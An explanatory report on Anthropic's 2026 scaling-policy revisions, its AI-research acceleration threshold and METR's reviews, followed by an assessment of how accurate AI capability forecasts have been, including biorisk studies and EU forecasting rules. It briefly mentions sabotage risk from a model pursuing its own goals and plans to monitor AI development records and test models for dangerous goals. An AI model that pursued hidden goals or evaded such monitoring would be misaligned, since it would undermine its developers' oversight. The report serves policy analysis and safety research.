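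If Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier. It again took a precaution without finding that the threshold had been crossed, though this time the precaution was a document and took relatively little effort.

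Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole structure. Anthropic gave three reasons, one of which was the zone of ambiguity. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show the evidence to other developers and to governments and persuade them to act too. But its models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them, and because Anthropic was itself uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to act. The precautionary approach had protected Anthropic's users but hadn't produced evidence that would persuade a legislature.

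The second reason was political, as governments had acted slowly and the emphasis in the United States had shifted to competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

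Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined their purpose. Instead, its current policy separately lists, for each threshold, what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own, because if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers might set the pace.

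This weakens the "then" part of the if-then commitment. Under the earlier policy, a model that crossed a threshold needed certain safeguards whatever other companies did. Under version 3, crossing a threshold leads to company plans, some of them demanding, and to recommendations that Anthropic will follow fully only if other companies do. Holden Karnofsky, whose primer described the tripwire for weapons advice, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in a personal capacity. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that the policy's text had warned of this possibility.

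The wording of the thresholds has also changed. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified the research threshold after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to how fast AI systems improve or to how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic said it had meant the first and that the substance of the policy was unchanged. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

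Under the April clarification, the threshold Anthropic says it intended would come much later than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which gives the policy's ninefold growth in effective compute. Twice the normal rate is 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, so researchers must fit three normal years of algorithmic progress into one. They would have to work more than three times as fast to do this, because they also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of that. Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling the rate of progress and sustaining it might require researchers to work about ten times as fast.

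### A forecast inside the threshold

Under version 3.4, a model can meet the research threshold in one of two ways. It might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might speed up dramatically, which the policy defines by several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI.
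- That rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The word "expect" allows a forecast to count. The policy doesn't specify how strongly the company has to expect the doubling, or how soon.

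Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) was the first big test of the revised threshold. It covers the company's models as of July 15, including two it hadn't released. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, the report stated that progress had not yet doubled but that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compared two conflicting measurements of the more advanced of the unreleased models. On Anthropic's index of general capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's best released model, about a month's worth of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for the released model. Mowshowitz suspected that the index understated the unreleased model's capabilities because Anthropic had built that model for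 internal work. Someone had to decide which result was better evidence of whether the model had crossed the threshold.

METR, which saw the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version had understated it. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July 15.

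Both 1.97 and 1.2 are less than 2, and the public report gave readers no way to tell which was closer to the truth. The estimate of 1.97 is also within 2 percent of 2, and no one can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. If estimates of this kind were typically off by 0.3, a reading of 1.97 would mean a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. This isn't the probability of crossing the threshold, which has other conditions, including the role of automation. But the chance was clearly too high to rule out, and that would have been enough to act on by the standard Anthropic had applied to Opus 4 and biological weapons.

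Over the next few months the company's position changed quickly, as Zinner traced through its public documents. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some of the most important statements appeared in its prospectus:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report, covering models as of July 15 | Not met |
| November 2 | First amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
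| November 5 | METR's review of the Risk Report | Plausible that the July models had crossed it |
| November 9 | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amended prospectus | Met, on the basis of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The company said the second rested on what it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Others thought the evidence already observed was enough. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted material, argued on November 6 that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and METR's investigators thought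 AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing.

Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for more measurements. By the time a trend in test scores shows faster progress, the research that caused the speedup is already finished. The company admitted in the November 2 prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward.

On November 10, Anthropic acted roughly as the Weather Service had at Hawkins, where it warned of a flood while the Sabine River was still below flood stage. But the Hawkins bulletin also gave the expected crest and the hours at which the river would rise above flood stage and fall below it. Zinner found that Anthropic's filing didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

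Anthropic has predictions of how future models will score, but METR listed them among the evidence that Anthropic had not let it publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore can't see the forecast on which the verdict rests, or check it later.

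It is also unclear how much Anthropic must do after determining that it has met the threshold. Its plans for this threshold include doing ambitious security research, keeping complete records of its AI development and having AI systems search them for suspicious behavior, and regularly testing whether its models have acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. The rule about outside review applies when a model crosses the threshold, but the November determination was about the company's overall progress and about models that don't exist yet. A strict reader could conclude that Anthropic had met the threshold without any of its models being capable enough to trigger the review.

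### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement came in a follow-up to a September essay calling for slower AI development, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

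The delay came after the company had declared the research threshold met, but Amodei didn't present it as a consequence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require stronger security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

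Anthropic's plans for the threshold don't call for a delay in training. Version 3.1 had explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and the November decision used that freedom. That decision suggests that a developer can take an expensive precaution without first settling whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Similarly, a duty officer at a flood service who sees a worrying forecast may move equipment before any trigger requires it.

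But if Amodei had decided not to delay, nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. The passage specifies a minimum delay but not the level of security or alignment needed to start training. An outsider could check in January whether six weeks had passed, but would find it much harder to check whether the model was now safe to train.

### The case for verdicts

A published verdict with fixed consequences is easier to enforce than a promise to use good judgment, because it has a date and a yes-or-no answer. People who can't evaluate a biology test can still ask whether the promised safeguards are in place. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it reported that one set of tests had been finished three days late. The lapse was trivial, but the company could identify and admit it only because the policy had set a definite interval for testing.

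Verdicts can also lead a company to build safeguards. Anthropic credits the earlier version of its policy with making safeguards a condition of launching new models, and says that needing to meet the ASL-3 standard led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. An engineer asking for staff to build a classifier has a stronger case if the company can't release its next model without one than if the chance of danger has risen from 8 to 11 percent.

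Publishing a probability instead of a verdict doesn't remove the uncertainty that makes the verdict difficult. Executives still have to decide whether to release the model, and they have more room to argue about that decision when they are given a number. A threshold of "significant help" is vague, but it at least describes the danger. Two people could agree that there was a 20 percent chance of crossing it and still disagree about what counts as significant help.

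Verdicts have these advantages only if the developer keeps the threshold fixed and follows through when a model crosses it. Mowshowitz wrote that he takes policies like Anthropic's seriously but no longer literally. He expected a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically fell short. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made good release decisions, but he wanted them to honor thresholds even when they believed a crossing shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to launch can always find a reason to dismiss one.

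Mowshowitz accepted that developers should be able to relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, because otherwise they would avoid writing strict rules. But he argued that the bar for changing a rule should be much higher than it is now, especially when a developer is responding to a crossing that is about to happen. At least one of Anthropic's 2026 revisions cleared up a real ambiguity, so his worry doesn't apply to all of them. But the company clarified how to measure the acceleration of its research only months before it judged that it had met the threshold.

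## How accurate are forecasts of AI capabilities?

When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, it relied on predictions about future models that it has not published. Others have published dated predictions about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to give a rough idea of how accurate such forecasts are. Most of these forecasts are about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers give to successive models. Very few are about the dangers that developers' thresholds describe.

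### What goes into a forecast

The simplest method is to extend a curve. A forecaster plots the best scores so far against either the date of each model's release or the computing power that went into training it, and reads off where the curve will be next year. Because a score can't go above 100 percent, the usual choice is an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(a × x + b)

Here x is the date or the logarithm of the computing power, a and b are constants chosen to fit the curve to past results, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

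A two-step method first predicts a rating of a model's general ability, then converts that rating into a benchmark score. This helps when only a few leading models have taken a particular test, because many more have a general rating. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research and the MATS research program, uses two such ratings. Elo works like a chess rating and comes from a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. PC-1 is a weighted combination of many benchmark scores that accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in them. The researchers used a straight line to predict the rating from date or computing power, then an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating.

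They tested each method on the past. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted the curves to older models and compared the predictions with the scores of newer leading ones:

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Computing power → score | 12 |
| Release date → score | 13 |
| Computing power → Elo → score | 20 |
| Release date → Elo → score | 10 |
| Computing power → PC-1 → score | 11 |
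| Release date → PC-1 → score | 8 |

The two best methods start from a model's release date, which is probably a proxy for both growth in computing power and better algorithms. Release dates are also public, while companies have mostly stopped disclosing how much computing power they use. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the errors measured in these tests are a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts made a year ahead.

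METR measures AI capability by the length of tasks instead of a test score. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. Then it runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which that chance is 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, and that the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. People make forecasts by assuming that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate.

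The remaining method is to ask people. Surveys and tournaments collect predictions from AI researchers, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many topics). Organizers usually report the median prediction. People can allow for things that a curve leaves out, such as a new training technique, but they can also misjudge them.

### Benchmark scores one year ahead

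The clearest test so far is a survey that the website AI Digest ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). In it, 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks, using release dates and Elo ratings.

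| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 (0.03 too low) | 0.73 (0.40 too low) | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% (7 points too high) | 87% (6 too high) | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% (20 too low) | 66% (16 too low) | 82% |
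| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% (13 too low) | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% (1 too low) | none | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which helped some respondents, because o3 raised the best scores to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath. But even starting from o3's scores, a forecast of no change would have missed by 30 points. The respondents therefore showed skill at forecasting a year ahead.

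The respondents' forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written and found two likely causes. Some had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating the trend in its scores. Others had expected companies not to publicize high hacking scores, so they were partly predicting what companies would disclose.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast RE-Bench least accurately, where they had only results from testers who made little effort to get a model's best performance. The score of 1.13 also covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of their data came from models that predated a new way of training models to reason at length before answering.

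They also forecast when a model would cross a threshold, a score of 1 on RE-Bench, which would match human experts. Their best guess was around December 2026, and they were 95 percent confident that it would happen between August 2025 and May 2033. A model did it by the end of 2025, about a year ahead of the best guess but within the range. However, a range of almost eight years is little use to a security team deciding whether to start a six-month project now.

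### Experts looking further ahead

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long forecasting exercise about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to reach an answer. On four AI questions, participants had given these probabilities to what later happened:

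| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Models' actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Models' actual score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Models' actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four unlikely outcomes in a row are harder to attribute to bad luck than one, and they suggest that both groups expected much slower progress. Yet both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

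Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

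Forecasters made an even larger error in a later study. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. The median answer was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that when researchers tested a team of leading virologists for comparison, they found that o3, released in April 2025, already matched it.

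The forecast was wrong by more than five years. Part of the error seems to have been about the present, because nobody had yet measured how well a top team would do. A flood forecaster would have similar trouble predicting when a river will pass a mark that nobody has surveyed.

### METR's trend and the 2026 measurements

In March 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR noted that the pace might have risen to one doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this.

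A reader in early 2025 could have extended either trend. The table below extends both from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, using four months for the faster pace. The first two measurements come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

| When METR reported it | Model | Measured horizon | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
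|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3.7 hours | 11 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week (40 hours) | 6.7 hours | 32 hours |

The long-run trend was based on far more data, but its forecasts were four to six times too low. The faster trend's forecasts were also too low, but by less than a factor of two where METR could measure the horizon properly. Forecasters on an online platform did reasonably well on a related question. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post from the second half of 2025, reports that they gave a 69 percent chance of METR measuring a horizon of at least eight hours by August 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that mark six months before that date.

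Forecasts depend heavily on the starting year chosen for the trend. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon's doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over one year, these rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17. The data don't show which period a forecaster should use. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

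The measurements are also uncertain. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. It first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected this to 12. By May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

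An error of that size has a fairly small effect on a forecast of when models will pass a fixed length. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the crossing date by just under five months. An error in the doubling time matters more, because its effect grows with lead time.

A steady doubling time also doesn't guarantee steady growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth after it may have come from crossing this easy range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range, so the effect can't explain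 the growth since early 2025.

For its November 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. The trend continued on tasks with answers that a computer can check. But when models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Extending the time-horizon curve is a poor way to predict when models will be able to do that kind of work.

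Expert panels have struggled to keep up with the same measurements. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel to forecast the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at 80 percent reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that the median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The 80 percent horizon has usually been a fifth to a quarter of the 50 percent one. If that ratio still holds, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours implies 8 to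 10 hours at 80 percent, so a model may already have reached the level that the median expert expected by 2030.

### Do the errors lean one way?

When forecasters have been wrong about test scores, models have usually improved faster than they expected. This pattern began before the 2022 tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 forecasting contest and its follow-up for 2023. Forecasters in both underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

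There are clear exceptions. Both sets of forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario *AI 2027*, which a team of forecasters published in 2025, predicted that models would score 85 percent on that benchmark by the middle of the year, but the best reached 74.5 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace it had predicted. The predicted pace also implied a time horizon of about three work weeks at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. In November GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about one week at only 50 percent reliability.

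Accuracy therefore seems to depend on who makes the forecast. The superforecasters of 2022 mostly expected slow progress, and their forecasts were much too low. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and their median forecast was close. The *AI 2027* team expected even faster change and overshot. All these results come from a few years of rapid progress, so they don't show that people who expect rapid progress are always the better forecasters.

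AI progress may also have been speeding up, in which case forecasts that extend an older trend will be too low. METR estimated that progress in benchmark scores at Anthropic sped up 1.9-fold (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), so extending only the earlier slope would have predicted about half of the gain. But forecasts that allow for acceleration can be extreme. Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away.

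Flood services correct their models for consistent past errors, and someone using AI forecasts might similarly move every predicted date earlier. A modest shift seems reasonable for benchmark scores, but a large one would repeat the mistake of *AI 2027*. Moving the dates earlier would also have made the next set of forecasts worse.

### From a test score to a danger

Developers' thresholds describe harm that someone could do with a model's help, so a forecast of a test score is useful only if the score says something about that harm. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that, by some date, a model will be able to help a novice make a dangerous virus, and suppose no model could do this without first beating virologists on a written test. Then:

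P(novice gets real help) = P(model beats the test) × P(real help, if it beats the test)

Suppose an AI model has a 90 percent chance of beating the test. The chance that it both beats the test and succeeds in the laboratory could be 9 percent or 72 percent, depending on whether the chance that success carries over is 10 percent or 80 percent. Better forecasting might raise the 90 percent to 99, but the range would stay about as wide, because almost all of the uncertainty is about whether success on the test carries over to the laboratory.

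For virology, researchers have measured part of that link. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, written with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Experts averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. In the biorisk survey, the median expert had put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if a model matched a top team on this test, so o3's score, taken literally, implies a fivefold increase in risk.

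The nonprofit Active Site then tested what novices could do with such models. It gave 153 people eight weeks, a supplied laboratory and minimal instructions, and asked them to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Half had the internet only. The others also had several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results:

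| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So forecasters who had greatly underestimated scores on the written test, as a group, greatly overestimated the laboratory results. A developer that had used a good forecast of the test score as a forecast of danger would have expected the danger too early, by an unknown amount.

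The trial doesn't prove that the models were harmless. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. But if the true rate with AI had been 27 percent, about twenty people in that group should have succeeded. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

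Even success in the laboratory is only one step toward an attack. Forecasters thought the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 percent. Their estimate of the risk only roughly doubled for a fivefold rise in the success rate, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, the intention to do harm and a way to spread the virus. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a method for working through these steps, using past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

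*AI and Biological Risk* gives dates for two harm-based thresholds. It forecasts that AI could help novices acquire and use known biological weapons in late 2025, and help experts develop new ones in late 2026. The second date relies partly on METR's time horizons, which the paper calls "at best very weak proxies" for biological risk. Nobody can yet score the first date. OpenAI raised its own biological risk rating in 2025, but a company's announcement doesn't measure what novices can do.

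### Can tests of today's models predict tomorrow's?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't reliably predict the specific capabilities of future systems, and that this is a basic limitation of testing. A developer who treats one model's failure on a test as a sign that the next model will be safe is assuming that an easier, measurable ability always appears before the dangerous one, and early enough to leave time to act. But the gap between the two abilities might be shorter than the interval between tests, or one improvement, such as a better training method, might produce both at once.

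They also argued that tests can demonstrate a model's abilities but can't establish their limits. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. With better tools and prompts, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The setup can also make a large difference on ordinary benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best public setup known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62 percent, so a forecast based on the lower score would start with an error as large as a year's progress.

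Later evidence contradicts a sweeping version of their argument. At the end of 2024, several hundred people predicted five benchmark scores a year ahead, and their predictions were far more accurate than a forecast of no change. Forecasts that use a series of past models contain more information than a single test of the current one. The time-horizon trend has also continued through several changes in how companies train models.

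But Barnett and Thiergart were writing about specific capabilities, where the evidence supports them better. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which average performance across a large collection of tasks was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. Helping a novice grow a virus is closer to an individual task. Scores on particular tests can also jump suddenly. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent to about 25 percent within months of the benchmark's release, enough to cross a safety buffer of 20 points.

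On this evidence, forecasters are accurate enough to advise a developer that it should probably start preparing. A forecast that is off by a year can still justify hiring security staff or designing a better laboratory trial, since these are useful even if the danger arrives late. It is a much weaker reason to delay safeguards until the forecast date.

### How many forecasts have come due?

About thirty of the forecasts described above now have a known outcome. Nine come from the AI Digest survey and from Pimpale and colleagues, four from the 2022 tournament, about four from the earlier contests, and eight from *AI 2027*, excluding its predictions about computing power. A handful more concern virology and time horizons. Older tournaments add more. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes one from 2018 and 2019 with 100 questions and 2,700 predictions. Its average Brier score was 0.146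 (lower is better, and always saying 50 percent would score 0.25), but many of the questions were still open at the time.

Thirty forecasts are enough to show that forecasters have some skill and have often been too low, but too few to judge calibration, partly because most are single best guesses with no probability attached. Even if a forecaster were perfectly calibrated, ten forecasts of 30 percent could easily be followed by anywhere from zero to six events through luck alone. Estimating the true frequency to within 10 percentage points would take about 85 forecasts at that one probability. A flood service that checks hundreds of places every month has far more data.

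Best guesses provide a cruder check. If they are unbiased, about half of the outcomes should be higher and half lower. Of the eight benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025, six were too low. An unbiased forecaster would guess too low on six or more of eight about one time in seven, so these forecasts alone don't prove a bias. They also amount to fewer than eight independent tests, since they cover only five benchmarks, three of them twice, and the same advances in training raised scores on all five.

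The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new survey on benchmarks, revenue and other measures, which the organizers can score after the end of December. The Forecasting Research Institute questions its panel every month. Both will add to the record on test scores. No one has yet been able to score a forecast about the thresholds in developers' policies against real-world evidence, and the closest substitute is one laboratory trial with about nine successes.

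## What would a published capability forecast contain?

### The European forecasting duty

Some AI developers already have to estimate when their models will cross a threshold, although the public may never see the estimates. The requirement comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that gives makers of general-purpose AI models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory whose models could cause large-scale harm must write a safety framework that divides major risks into tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached. For each risk, it must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far.

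The estimate can be a range of dates or a full probability distribution, and companies can base it partly on surveys or on forecasts they make jointly. They must give their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. The wording refers to any model a company will "have", so it seems to include models kept for internal research, which are sometimes a developer's most capable.

A range of dates satisfies the rule but may not help anyone plan. A company that writes "six to eighteen months" might mean that a crossing in that period is almost certain or just more likely than not. The estimate can also be out of date. Signatories have to review their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual reviews. By comparison, the West Gulf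 River Forecast Center runs its forecasting cycle twice a day.

Signatories send the complete framework to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, within five business days of confirming it, and confidentiality rules protect the submission. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies publish only high-level summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, but a company could satisfy the Commission without publishing a forecast date.

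It is also unclear how much use the AI Office can make of the estimates. In a 2025 statement accompanying the *Code of Practice*, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that at the Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff. If no one at the Office can interpret a forecast, it could be wasted, as the noon flow reading in Valencia was.

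California law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework has a system of capability tiers, and a document like that would be a natural place for estimated dates. But requiring companies to publish a framework doesn't guarantee that it will be good. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and the median score was 18 percent.

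In June 2025, OpenAI publicly forecast that coming models would reach its High level in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. That left about a month to prepare, but "coming models" could just as easily have meant models a year away. Probabilities for several dates would have shown laboratories and governments how soon they might need to act.

### METR's templates

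METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a more useful estimate could look like. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer, mainly to show how a company might meet the European requirements, and doesn't present it as an ideal policy. For each risk, the developer fills in the probability of exceeding its current highest tier within a certain number of months. It also gives 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, along with its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

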